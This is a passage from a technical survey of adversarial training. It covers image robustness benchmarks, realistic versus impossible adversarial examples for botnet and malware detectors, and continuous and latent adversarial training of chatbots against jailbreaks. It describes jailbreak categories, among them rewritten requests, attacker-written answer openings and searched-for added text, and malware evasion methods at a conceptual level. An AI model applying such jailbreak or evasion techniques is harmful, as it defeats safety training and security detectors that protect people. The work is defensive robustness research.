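The first layer of the L∞-trained MNIST network had learned to ignore any pixel value below ε, its training limit. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, so an attacker who can raise each pixel only by ε can't affect most of the layer's filters, but one who raises fewer pixels by more can. The network's accuracy was 91.4% under the L∞ attack and 11.3% under attacks of limited L2 distance.

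### Weather, warping and texture

To measure protection against a wider range of changes, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, put together a test called ImageNet-UA. It uses six attacks that nobody is supposed to train on:

- L1 changes;
- Elastic, which smoothly warps the image;
- JPEG, the compression attack that Laidlaw and colleagues also used;
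- Fog and Snow, which simulate weather;
- Gabor, which overlays a striped texture.

A program optimises each change against the network, for example by adjusting the intensity and direction of the snowflakes. The optimised snow is lighter than random snow, yet it causes more errors.

Each attack runs at six sizes, from barely harmful to so large that even specialised networks mostly fail or people become confused. At the top sizes, some copied labels may therefore be doubtful. Because some attacks are harder to resist than others, the score for attack A compares the accuracy of model M with the best that adversarial training against A itself achieved, written ATA:

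$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

If the model's six accuracies add up to 150 and the specialists' to 300, the score is 50. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean over the six attacks. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 with different limits and otherwise the same procedure:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against L∞ | Score against L2 | mUAR, six unseen attacks |
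|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2400/255 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training on changes of a single step out of 255, which are surely invisible, more than doubled the score on unseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. The benefit Kireev and colleagues found for unoptimised corruptions therefore extends to visible changes optimised against the network. The bound by Dai and colleagues is consistent with this, but Kang and colleagues didn't measure the feature distances it depends on.

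Raising the L∞ limit beyond 8/255 lowered the score on unseen attacks (mUAR), even though the score against L∞ attacks was higher at 16/255 and 32/255. Tests against L∞ attacks alone would have made the network seem more robust. Kang and colleagues suggest that it was overfitting to L∞ changes. Lower clean accuracy can explain only part of the decline, because between 8/255 and 32/255 clean accuracy fell by about a tenth, while mUAR fell by a quarter. Wrong labels and failed optimisation, which affected the CIFAR-10 networks trained on large changes, may also have contributed.

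The kind of change used in training mattered at least as much as its size. L2 training reached an mUAR of 50.7, with higher clean accuracy than L∞ training at 16/255. The L2 limit allows about 6 steps per colour value if the attacker spreads the change evenly, but much larger changes in a small area. L2 training substantially improved the score against every attack except Fog. Adding L∞ changes doubled the computation and raised the mUAR only to 50.9. Networks trained on one of the test attacks could score above 80 against it, well above even the best general result.

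Training on AugMix's random edits gave some protection without any adversarial search. It raised the mUAR of another ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly increased its clean accuracy. The mUAR gain was still smaller than the gain from L∞ training at 1/255.

### Stickers, patches and backgrounds

Attackers in the physical world usually make large changes to part of a scene. Wu and colleagues simulated three such attacks on digital images: stickers on stop signs, patterned eyeglass frames on faces, and square patches placed anywhere. These attacks are somewhat stronger than real ones because nothing was printed or photographed, so the patterns didn't have to keep working when the angle or light changed.

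The comparison networks were trained on images with visible rectangles. A program slides a grey rectangle over each image to find the position that raises the loss most, then uses PGD to fill the rectangle with an adversarial pattern. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face or 5% of a traffic sign.

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, studied changes that people may see but are unlikely to find suspicious. Their attack splits a photo into a foreground, where a program predicts that people will look, and a background. It allows small changes in the foreground and much larger ones in the background, and maximises

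$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\,S(x+\delta)$$

S is the program's prediction of the share of a viewer's gaze that falls on the foreground. The second term penalizes changes that make the background eye-catching, and λ sets the weight of that term. The main experiment limited the L2 length of the change to 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background. A change of length 2 spread evenly over a whole photo moves each colour value by about 1.3 steps out of 255. A change of length 20 spread evenly over half the photo moves each value in that half by about 19 steps.

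The table below gives accuracy in percent. The last row comes from Tong and colleagues, and the others come from Wu and colleagues. "Small changes" means L2 training with a limit of 2 in the last row and L∞ training up to 16/255 in the others. "Visible changes" means training on rectangles or on large background changes.

| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on small changes | Trained on visible changes |
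|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on stop signs | 25.0 | 42.5 | 90.5 |
| Patch over 5% of a face | 80.7 | 48.3 | 98.7 |
| Patch over 10% of a face | 41.2 | 34.4 | 97.8 |
| Patch over 20% of a face | 9.8 | 23.5 | 81.2 |
| Patch over 5% of a traffic sign | 75.9 | 86.9 | 90.7 |
| Patch over 20% of a traffic sign | 33.1 | 51.1 | 72.3 |
| Large background changes | 0 | 9 | 47 |

Training on small changes helped in most of these tests, but never enough to match training on visible ones. Of the 40 signs in the stop-sign test, the L∞-trained network recognised 17 and the ordinary network 10. On faces with small patches, L∞ training was worse than no defence. It also did badly against eyeglass frames. The most robust L∞-trained version classified fewer than 40% of faces correctly under strong attacks, and fewer than 70% without an attack.

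Training with rectangles also helped against shapes it hadn't used, including the eyeglass frames, but this protection was limited. On faces, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 24.2% when the patch grew from 20% to 25% of the image. The network in the stop-sign row correctly classified 92.5% of unaltered signs of all types, compared with 98.7% after ordinary training, while the face network lost no accuracy on unaltered images. Wu and colleagues note that some rectangles covered the eyes or mouth and made the face harder for a person to recognise, so a few of the copied labels may have been doubtful.

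Tong and colleagues also tested both of their robust networks under an ordinary L2 attack with a limit of 2. The conventionally trained one kept 76% accuracy, and the one trained on background changes kept 75%. Enlarging the perturbation set tenfold in the background barely reduced accuracy at the original limit, unlike doubling the L∞ limit over the whole image. One likely reason is that noise behind an elephant seldom makes it look like another animal.

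The test set had only 100 images, so each percentage point represents one photo. On STL-10, another small photo dataset, training on background changes raised accuracy under the dual attack from 10% to 33%. The gaze-predicting program, rather than a person, determined whether the changes counted as unsuspicious. The attack also had to be designed for the network it was meant to fool, since images made to fool the ordinary network left the conventionally robust one at 93% accuracy.

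### Large models and masks people can see through

A newer comparison, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), covers much larger models. It tests 36 ready-made image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against six kinds of mostly visible change: random shifts in colour or brightness, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, common corruptions, and artistic versions such as paintings and embroidery. None of the attacks used the model's gradient, so these tests are easier for the models than a search for the worst case. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change.

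This rate, averaged over the six kinds, was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the drop per tenfold increase was only 0.5 points for data and 12.5 points for size. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million curated images without labels, had the lowest average rate, at 10.3%. Some models trained on over a hundred times more data had higher rates.

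These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training perturbations because the models differ in data, size, architecture and training goal, and the paper doesn't list any of them as adversarially trained. To measure that effect, researchers must train the same network on the same data and vary only the perturbations, as Kang and colleagues did.

Zimmerli and colleagues came closer to this in a second experiment, in which they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three passes through ImageNet. Half the images carried a mask of nested triangles at an opacity of 64 on a scale from 0 to 255. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but they didn't optimise the masks against the network, so it resembles ordinary training on edited images. The network became much more robust to masks with other shapes. Masks of five-sided and twenty-sided figures made the original network misclassify 38.7% and 46.8% of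 the images it had classified correctly, compared with fewer than 16% for the fine-tuned network. Robustness to masks in new colours improved less. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.0% to between 75% and 77% across the three fine-tuned versions.

The researchers also checked whether people could still recognise the masked objects. Six participants sorted photos into ten classes, with 25 photos at each opacity and no time limit. The mask had denser, six-sided figures that were not used to fine-tune the network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

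| Opacity of the mask | People | Original ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 64 | 97.3 | 89.3 | 99.1 |
| 96 | 96.0 | 52.1 | 97.4 |
| 128 | 93.3 | 26.2 | 87.2 |

At the highest opacity, the mask is plainly visible, but participants made 10 mistakes in 150 answers, so it almost always preserves the label. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people were more robust than the models at every opacity. In their results, however, the fine-tuned network scored slightly higher than people at 64 and 96, although the networks classified the full dataset and the people only a small sample. At 128, twice the opacity used in fine-tuning, people did better by 6 points.

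## Text, network traffic and malware: training on inputs that could not exist

Any grid of colour values makes a picture, so an altered photo is always a possible input, however odd it looks. Text, network traffic and computer programs have stricter rules, and one changed byte can stop a program from running. A classifier for programs or traffic usually reads a feature vector, which is a list of numbers computed from the object, rather than the object itself. A search that edits those numbers can produce a list that no real object would have. Outside images, the main question is therefore whether a training example has to be valid.

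### Altering the numbers or altering the object

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give an example from the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The detector's features include the total number of bytes, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. Real traffic always satisfies

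$$\text{total bytes}=\text{connections}\times\text{bytes per connection}$$

Suppose a computer opens 10 connections of 500 bytes each, for a total of 5,000 bytes. PGD treats the three numbers as independent and might change them to 10.4 connections, 480 bytes per connection and 5,100 bytes in total. No attacker could send traffic with these features, because a computer can't open 0.4 of a connection, and 10.4 times 480 is 4,992, not 5,100.

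An attack that edits the vector in this way is a feature-space attack. A problem-space attack edits the object and then recomputes its features. If z is a program and φ computes its features, the attacker chooses a series of edits T, such as adding an unused section, and the detector receives φ(T(z)). The search is slow because φ has no gradient to show which edit would help, and an attacker usually can't run φ backwards to turn a promising vector into a program. For malware, the correct label depends on what the program does, so researchers can run the altered program in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check whether it still does harm.

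Constrained feature-space attacks are a compromise. They edit the vector but follow written rules, such as the one for total bytes, so they can still produce unrealistic inputs if the rules are incomplete. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), for example, lets the attacker directly change only the traffic features that an attacker controls, and recomputes the totals that depend on them. It doesn't claim that an attacker could produce every resulting vector by editing real packets.

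### Cheap attacks in training, realistic attacks in the test

Dyrmishi and colleagues wanted to know whether training on cheap, unrealistic examples protects a model against realistic attacks. They compared the two kinds of training in three domains, with the same number of adversarial examples for each:

| Domain | Model | Cheap attack (seconds per example) | Realistic attack (seconds per example) |
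|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DistilBERT, a small language model | DeepWordBug (0.15) | TextFooler (0.7), PWWS (0.57) |
| Botnet traffic | Neural network | PGD (0.12) | FENCE (0.95) |
| Windows malware | Random forest, a vote among 100 decision trees | PGD (0.002) | AIMED (45.3) |

The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as the unrealistic attack in the same domain. At these speeds, generating 1,500 malware examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD. Realistic attacks also require more engineering, because researchers have to design edits that keep a program working and run the malware in isolation to protect their own computers.

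#### Misspelled and reworded text

DeepWordBug finds the words that most affect the model's answer and changes characters in them, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces such words with near-synonyms, which gives "faintly executed comedy". PWWS also uses synonyms but chooses the words differently. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT to classify film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes), tweets (Tweet Offensive) and news items (AG News). Adversarial training consisted of one pass through unaltered text and four passes through altered text. The table gives robust accuracy in percent:

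| Dataset | Test attack | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.2 | 43.21 |
| Tweet Offensive | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |

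Training on misspellings (DeepWordBug) helped in every case, but less than training on synonyms (TextFooler). The benefit of TextFooler training carried over to PWWS, an attack not used in training. Clean accuracy fell by at most 4 points. The researchers then extended DeepWordBug training from 5 passes to 20, which gave the model about four times as many altered sentences. Accuracy fluctuated but never reached the level that TextFooler training had reached in 5 passes.

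These results are weak evidence about invalid inputs, because people post misspelled text every day and others can read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues class DeepWordBug's sentences as unrealistic because a spelling checker would catch them. The proofreading service they used filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of readable change, one of which is easier to correct. A test of invalid text would use vectors that match no words.

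#### Botnet traffic

The botnet experiment used impossible inputs, since none of the PGD examples satisfied the known rules for traffic features. The examples from FENCE, a constrained feature-space attack, all satisfied them. When FENCE changes one feature, it updates the related features to match. The researchers stopped each PGD search once it found an example that fooled the model, as in the friendly adversarial training of Zhang and colleagues.

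They trained a separate detector for each of three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, and measured performance on unaltered traffic by ROC AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random botnet example higher than a random normal one. Random guessing would give a ROC AUC of 50%.

| Botnet | Training | ROC AUC (%) | Accuracy under FENCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.54 | 0 |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30 | 100 |
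| Neris | FENCE | 96.61 | 100 |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.52 | 84.85 |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52 | 100 |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64 | 100 |
| Virut | Ordinary | 79.96 | 70.84 |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75 | 100 |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91 | 100 |

At least in these three cases, training examples didn't have to be valid. PGD training gave complete protection against FENCE in all three, and it reduced ROC AUC less than training on FENCE's own examples did.

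Neris provides most of the evidence, because FENCE had fooled that detector every time. The Rbot and Virut detectors already withstood most attacks, and the Rbot detector was only moderately better than guessing even before it was attacked. A detector this poor can still have a robust accuracy of 100%, because the attacks start only from botnet traffic that it catches. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so it can't show whether the trained detectors achieve 100% partly by raising more false alarms.

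#### Windows malware

AIMED makes ten changes to a malicious program file to find a variant that evades the detector. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising variants, and runs each variant in a sandbox to check that the program still works. The detector uses 24,222 features of the file, such as its headers and the system functions it imports.

A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD against a neural network trained on the same data. They also used MoEvA2, a genetic feature-space attack, with and without rules about valid files. One rule is that the number of individual imports marked as present can't exceed the recorded total. They generated examples from 1,500 malicious files with each attack and retrained the forest on them:

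| Examples added in training | Examples that obey the rules | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AIMED (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20 | 95.24 |

Only AIMED's examples helped. Increasing the number of examples from the other attacks to 6,000 made no difference. MoEvA2's failure shows that examples can satisfy the rules and still not help, though the rules don't guarantee that a working program with an example's features exists.

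### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by arguing that unrealistic examples help if they move the input in the same direction as realistic ones, and about as far.

They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For distance, they use a measure they call aggressiveness. If x is the original, x̂ the altered version, and xⁿⁿ the nearest real example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class, then

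$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

where D is Euclidean distance. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the input half as far as the nearest such example. They left out AG News because it has more than two classes. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy figures. It gives the gain from cheap training as a share of the gain from realistic training, tested against TextFooler, FENCE or AIMED.

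| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Tweet Offensive | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

This account explains why malware differs from the other domains, but not why those domains differ from each other. On Tweet Offensive, the unrealistic and realistic attacks moved inputs in similar directions and by similar distances, yet training on the unrealistic attacks achieved only a quarter of the gain. On Neris, the directions were slightly less similar and FENCE moved inputs four times as far as PGD, but PGD training achieved the full gain. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the botnet attacks as similarly aggressive,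 which is hard to accept for Neris and Virut.

The paper gives two more explanations. For text, TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so DeepWordBug's may not have covered many of them. However, the measure of spread is a sum of distances, so it also grows with the number of examples. For botnets, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. This shared feature probably matters more than the overall direction of the changes, because a detector that stops relying on it is harder to fool with either attack.

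The researchers developed this explanation after seeing results from only three domains, and didn't test its predictions on a fourth. The measurements also aren't fully comparable across domains. For text, they come from the model's last layer, where any successful attack has to move a sentence toward the other class, so a high cosine similarity is expected. For botnets and malware, they come from the input features. The malware experiment also differs from the others in its model and training procedure, and the PGD examples may not have fooled the forest, because PGD attacked a different model.

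The covering argument fits the three results at least as well. PGD and FENCE had the same Euclidean limit in training, so PGD's perturbation set contained FENCE's valid examples along with many impossible ones. Changing a letter or two doesn't turn "poorly" into "faintly", and AIMED changed the malware features far more than PGD did. This explanation is also retrospective, and PGD stopped early, so it didn't search its whole set thoroughly. One could test the explanation by enlarging the malware perturbation set until it contains AIMED's examples and seeing whether impossible examples then help.

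### Features the attacker can't change

Invalid training examples had already given mixed results in an earlier study of malicious PDF files, by Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Their feature-space search starts from a malicious file's vector x_M and looks for a vector x that minimises

$$f(x)+\lambda\lVert x-x_M\rVert_2^2$$

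where f(x) is the detector's score for maliciousness, and λ sets the penalty for changing many features. The result may be impossible. For example, adding an object to a PDF and changing nothing else makes the file larger, but the search can add the object and reduce the file size.

The realistic attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and checks in a sandbox that the file is still malicious. EvadeML modified 40 malicious files for retraining and 100 others for the test. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, classify a file by how its objects are connected. PDFRate uses the file's content and metadata, such as how often certain keywords occur. Robustness here is the percentage of the 100 test files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

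| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on edited vectors | Edited vectors, conserved features fixed | Retrained on real altered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

Training on edited vectors gave the first two detectors limited protection and PDFRate complete protection. PDFRate was also fully robust without retraining when each feature recorded only whether a value was zero. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the choice of training examples. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) similarly argues for solving the problem in the features, since an attacker can change almost any of the usual ones by adding useless sections or calls to a program.

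The fourth column shows the effect of holding fixed what Tong and colleagues call conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. An example is the entry that runs a script when someone opens the PDF. SL2013 has only 8 conserved features out of 6,087, and Hidost has 7 out of 961. Holding them fixed during the search raised robustness from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Even with this restriction, many of the edited vectors may still have been impossible.

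Fixing the conserved features probably helped by keeping the labels correct. If the search removes the script that carries out the attack, the vector describes a harmless file, but training still labels it malicious. MoEvA2's rules mostly concern whether a file's features fit together, which may be why they helped less. Fixing the conserved features also reduced the damage to ordinary detection, especially for detectors set to raise very few false alarms, as we would expect if it removed wrong labels. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, restrict the training adversary for a related reason, arguing that an unrestricted one can make the classifier too pessimistic.

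Choosing the conserved features by hand was less reliable. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, robustness rose to 100% for SL2013 but only to 53% for Hidost.

#### Valid examples from only one attack

Detectors trained on real altered files were over 95% robust against EvadeML but often failed against other attacks. MalGAN, which adds features of harmless files to malicious ones, evaded most of these detectors every time, but it never evaded the versions trained on edited vectors with conserved features fixed. Another attack disguised the names of PDF entries by writing them in a numerical code. Against this attack, the numerical PDFRate detector was about 30% robust after training on real altered files and 100% robust after training on edited vectors.

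EvadeML's files were all valid but represented only one way of altering a PDF, while the edited vectors covered a wider range of changes, though some were impossible inputs. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *REPLICANT* that Android detectors trained on one realistic attack could also remain highly vulnerable to another.

### Whether later studies agree

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) repeats the negative malware result with neural networks. The detector it studies converts Windows programs into images and classifies them with a ResNet-18. PGD changed the pixels by up to 2/255 or 8/255 without checking whether any working program could produce the new image. The realistic attack, MalGuise, reroutes a program's function calls through added code that does nothing, so the program behaves as before.

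PGD fooled the undefended detector every time, but fooled the most robust PGD-trained version only 12.1% of the time at 8/255. PGD training gave no clear protection against MalGuise, which succeeded 12.9% of the time against the undefended detector and between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six PGD-trained versions. Training on programs altered by MalGuise reduced its success rate to 5.1%, and detection of unaltered malware barely fell. The detectors trained this way remained completely vulnerable to PGD.

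The differences are uncertain because MalGuise rarely succeeded in the first place and its success rate varied widely from month to month. They may also have a cause other than invalid training examples. Li and colleagues point out that PGD changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. Likewise, in the image experiments, training on small changes gave incomplete protection against stickers and patches, although every training image was valid.

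Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, dispute the general claim that valid examples are better for training. In their experiments on Android malware, valid examples improved robustness only under certain conditions, and the results depended heavily on the model's architecture and the structure of its features.

The question would be easier to study if valid examples took less computation to generate. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that most existing algorithms do poorly at producing feasible, effective examples for the traffic of internet-connected devices. Dyrmishi and colleagues had suggested learning the rules from realistic examples and building them into attacks like PGD. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) introduces a gradient search that follows such rules and a procedure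 for learning them from data. This could work well for traffic totals. For malware, the learned rules would also need to exclude vectors that describe a harmless program, or training would still label some harmless programs as malicious.

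## Language models trained on altered vectors that match no text

Training on impossible inputs helped in some experiments on malware and network traffic and did nothing in others. Chatbot researchers have a stronger reason to try it, because valid training examples take so long to find. Developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer anyway. Training against jailbreaks means repeatedly finding new ones for the current model. Much recent work instead searches among vectors that match no text.

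### The cost of searching for words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel's colour value can be raised by one step, but a token can only be swapped for another token. The gradient shows which way to shift a token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model, but the shifted vector generally matches no token, so a search for real text has to try many candidates. An attacker who can add 20 tokens to a request, from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about 10⁹⁰ possible additions.

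Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided this search by training on the shifted vectors directly. Their method needs 20 passes through the model to make one adversarial example, while R2D2, an earlier method that trains on real added text, needs 2,570. One weight update took 3.2 seconds with their method and 1,568 seconds with R2D2, although R2D2's batches were four times as large. The difference in total cost is smaller. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $20 with Xhonneux and colleagues' method and $192 with R2D2.

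### One training update

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each training item has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer s, which is always the same short refusal. Write E(x) for the embeddings of the request's tokens. The search shifts each embedding by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, looking for the shifts that make the harmful answer most probable:

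$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta\bigl(h\mid E(x)+\delta\bigr)$$

Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,s,h)}\Bigl[-\log p_\theta\bigl(s\mid E(x)+\delta^*\bigr)+\log p_\theta\bigl(h\mid E(x)+\delta^*\bigr)\Bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{(u,a)}\log p_\theta(a\mid u)$$

The part in brackets is the safety loss, which falls as the refusal becomes more probable and the harmful answer less probable. The last term is the utility loss, computed on ordinary prompts u and their answers a, with no shifts applied. A model trained without the utility loss can end up refusing every prompt.

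Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.01. (Real answers contain many tokens, so their probabilities are far lower.) The program takes ten gradient steps, keeping every embedding within its limit, and the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.5. The safety loss is then −ln 0.2 + ln 0.5, or about 0.9, up from −4.5 before the search. The program adds the utility loss from some ordinary conversations, updates the weights and discards the shifted vectors. If the update changes the probabilities at those vectors to 0.3 and 0.4, the safety loss there falls to about 0.3.

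The copied label here is "refuse", and nobody can check it by reading the shifted vectors.

Real jailbreaks also lie outside the perturbation set. For the models with 7 billion parameters, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, so a shift of 5% covers less than 4% of the distance between them. Many jailbreaks add text, but shifting embeddings leaves the number of tokens unchanged. The covering argument therefore doesn't show that CAT will protect against real jailbreaks.

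### Results against real prompts

In 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow wanted to improve performance on ordinary text, as did many later researchers who shifted the embeddings of models such as BERT, an early language model. Xhonneux and colleagues instead asked whether such training would protect chatbots against jailbreaks written in real text.

They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests. CAT made the models more robust on average, though an attack in which another language model rewrites the request still often succeeded against two of them. On Zephyr-7B, that attack succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. But when *MixAT* tested published versions of both models, the rates were nearly reversed, at 42.5% after CAT and 7.5% after R2D2. Such comparisons are evidently unstable with 40 requests and different attack settings.

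Two further results support the use of shifted vectors. Fine-tuning the Gemma model on the same data without shifts did not make it more robust. Versions of Gemma with a lower loss on shifted embeddings also had a lower loss under a search for harmful added text. The correlation was 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that only about four versions were compared.

#### Moving the search to deeper layers

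Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the search from the embeddings to a hidden layer. If f is the part of the model up to that layer and g is the rest, latent adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

This is the usual formula with the perturbation added later in the network, much like Kireev and colleagues' layerwise training of image models. Casper and colleagues note that real inputs can't produce every possible set of activations. They see this as an advantage, because a failure that is hard to trigger with prompts in testing may be easy to trigger by shifting the activations directly. They weren't trying to stop an attacker who can edit activations, but they did clip each shifted activation to the range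 seen in the current batch to keep the search out of irrelevant regions.

Latent training made an image classifier more resistant to 18 unfamiliar attacks than training on pixel changes did. For a text classifier that recognised descriptions of injuries, latent training improved the trade-off between clean and robust performance by only about 1% compared with shifting embeddings. The robustness test used misleading passages written by people.

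Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the idea to chatbots. Their search aims for a particular harmful answer, as in CAT, and shifts the activations in four layers, each with its own limit. They combined it with shifted embeddings. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B:

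| Attack | Original model | Refusal training without shifts | With shifted embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Search for added text, two methods | 15.1 and 19.7 | 1.0 and 3.9 | 0.0 and 0.9 |
| Many examples plus added text | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

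The shifts reduced the success of every attack that still worked after refusal training. The Llama-3 comparison doesn't show how much the hidden layers contributed, because it has no version trained on shifted embeddings alone. The researchers also found ways to jailbreak the trained model by hand.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) later compared latent training with its own defence, using four models and thirteen attacks. Latent training made three of the models safer than the paper's defence could. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent training made the model much less useful.

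### Why training on embeddings might transfer to text

Coverage may not explain these results. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) looked for an explanation in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically.

The model learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N solved examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x_q. Every answer follows y = w·x, with a new w for each prompt, so the model has to infer w from the examples. The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. An embedding matrix W turns each x into Wx before that layer.

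In training, the adversary shifts each embedded example Wxᵢ by up to ε. In the test, the attacker can't reach the embeddings and instead shifts the last M examples themselves by up to ρ, which stands for adding harmful text to the end of a prompt. The exact training loss was too hard to minimise mathematically, so Fu and Wang minimised an upper bound on it. They prove that the resulting model's robust error R satisfies

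$$R\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The theorem requires that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs.

Suppose W has two singular values, both equal to 1. Ignoring the attack's strength, the fraction is 2 at ε = 0, 1 at ε = 1 and 0.12 at ε = 2. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5, the fraction is 257, 15 and 1 at the same three radii. The bound is lower when the radius is larger or when the matrix stretches all directions about equally.

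#### What the bound leaves open

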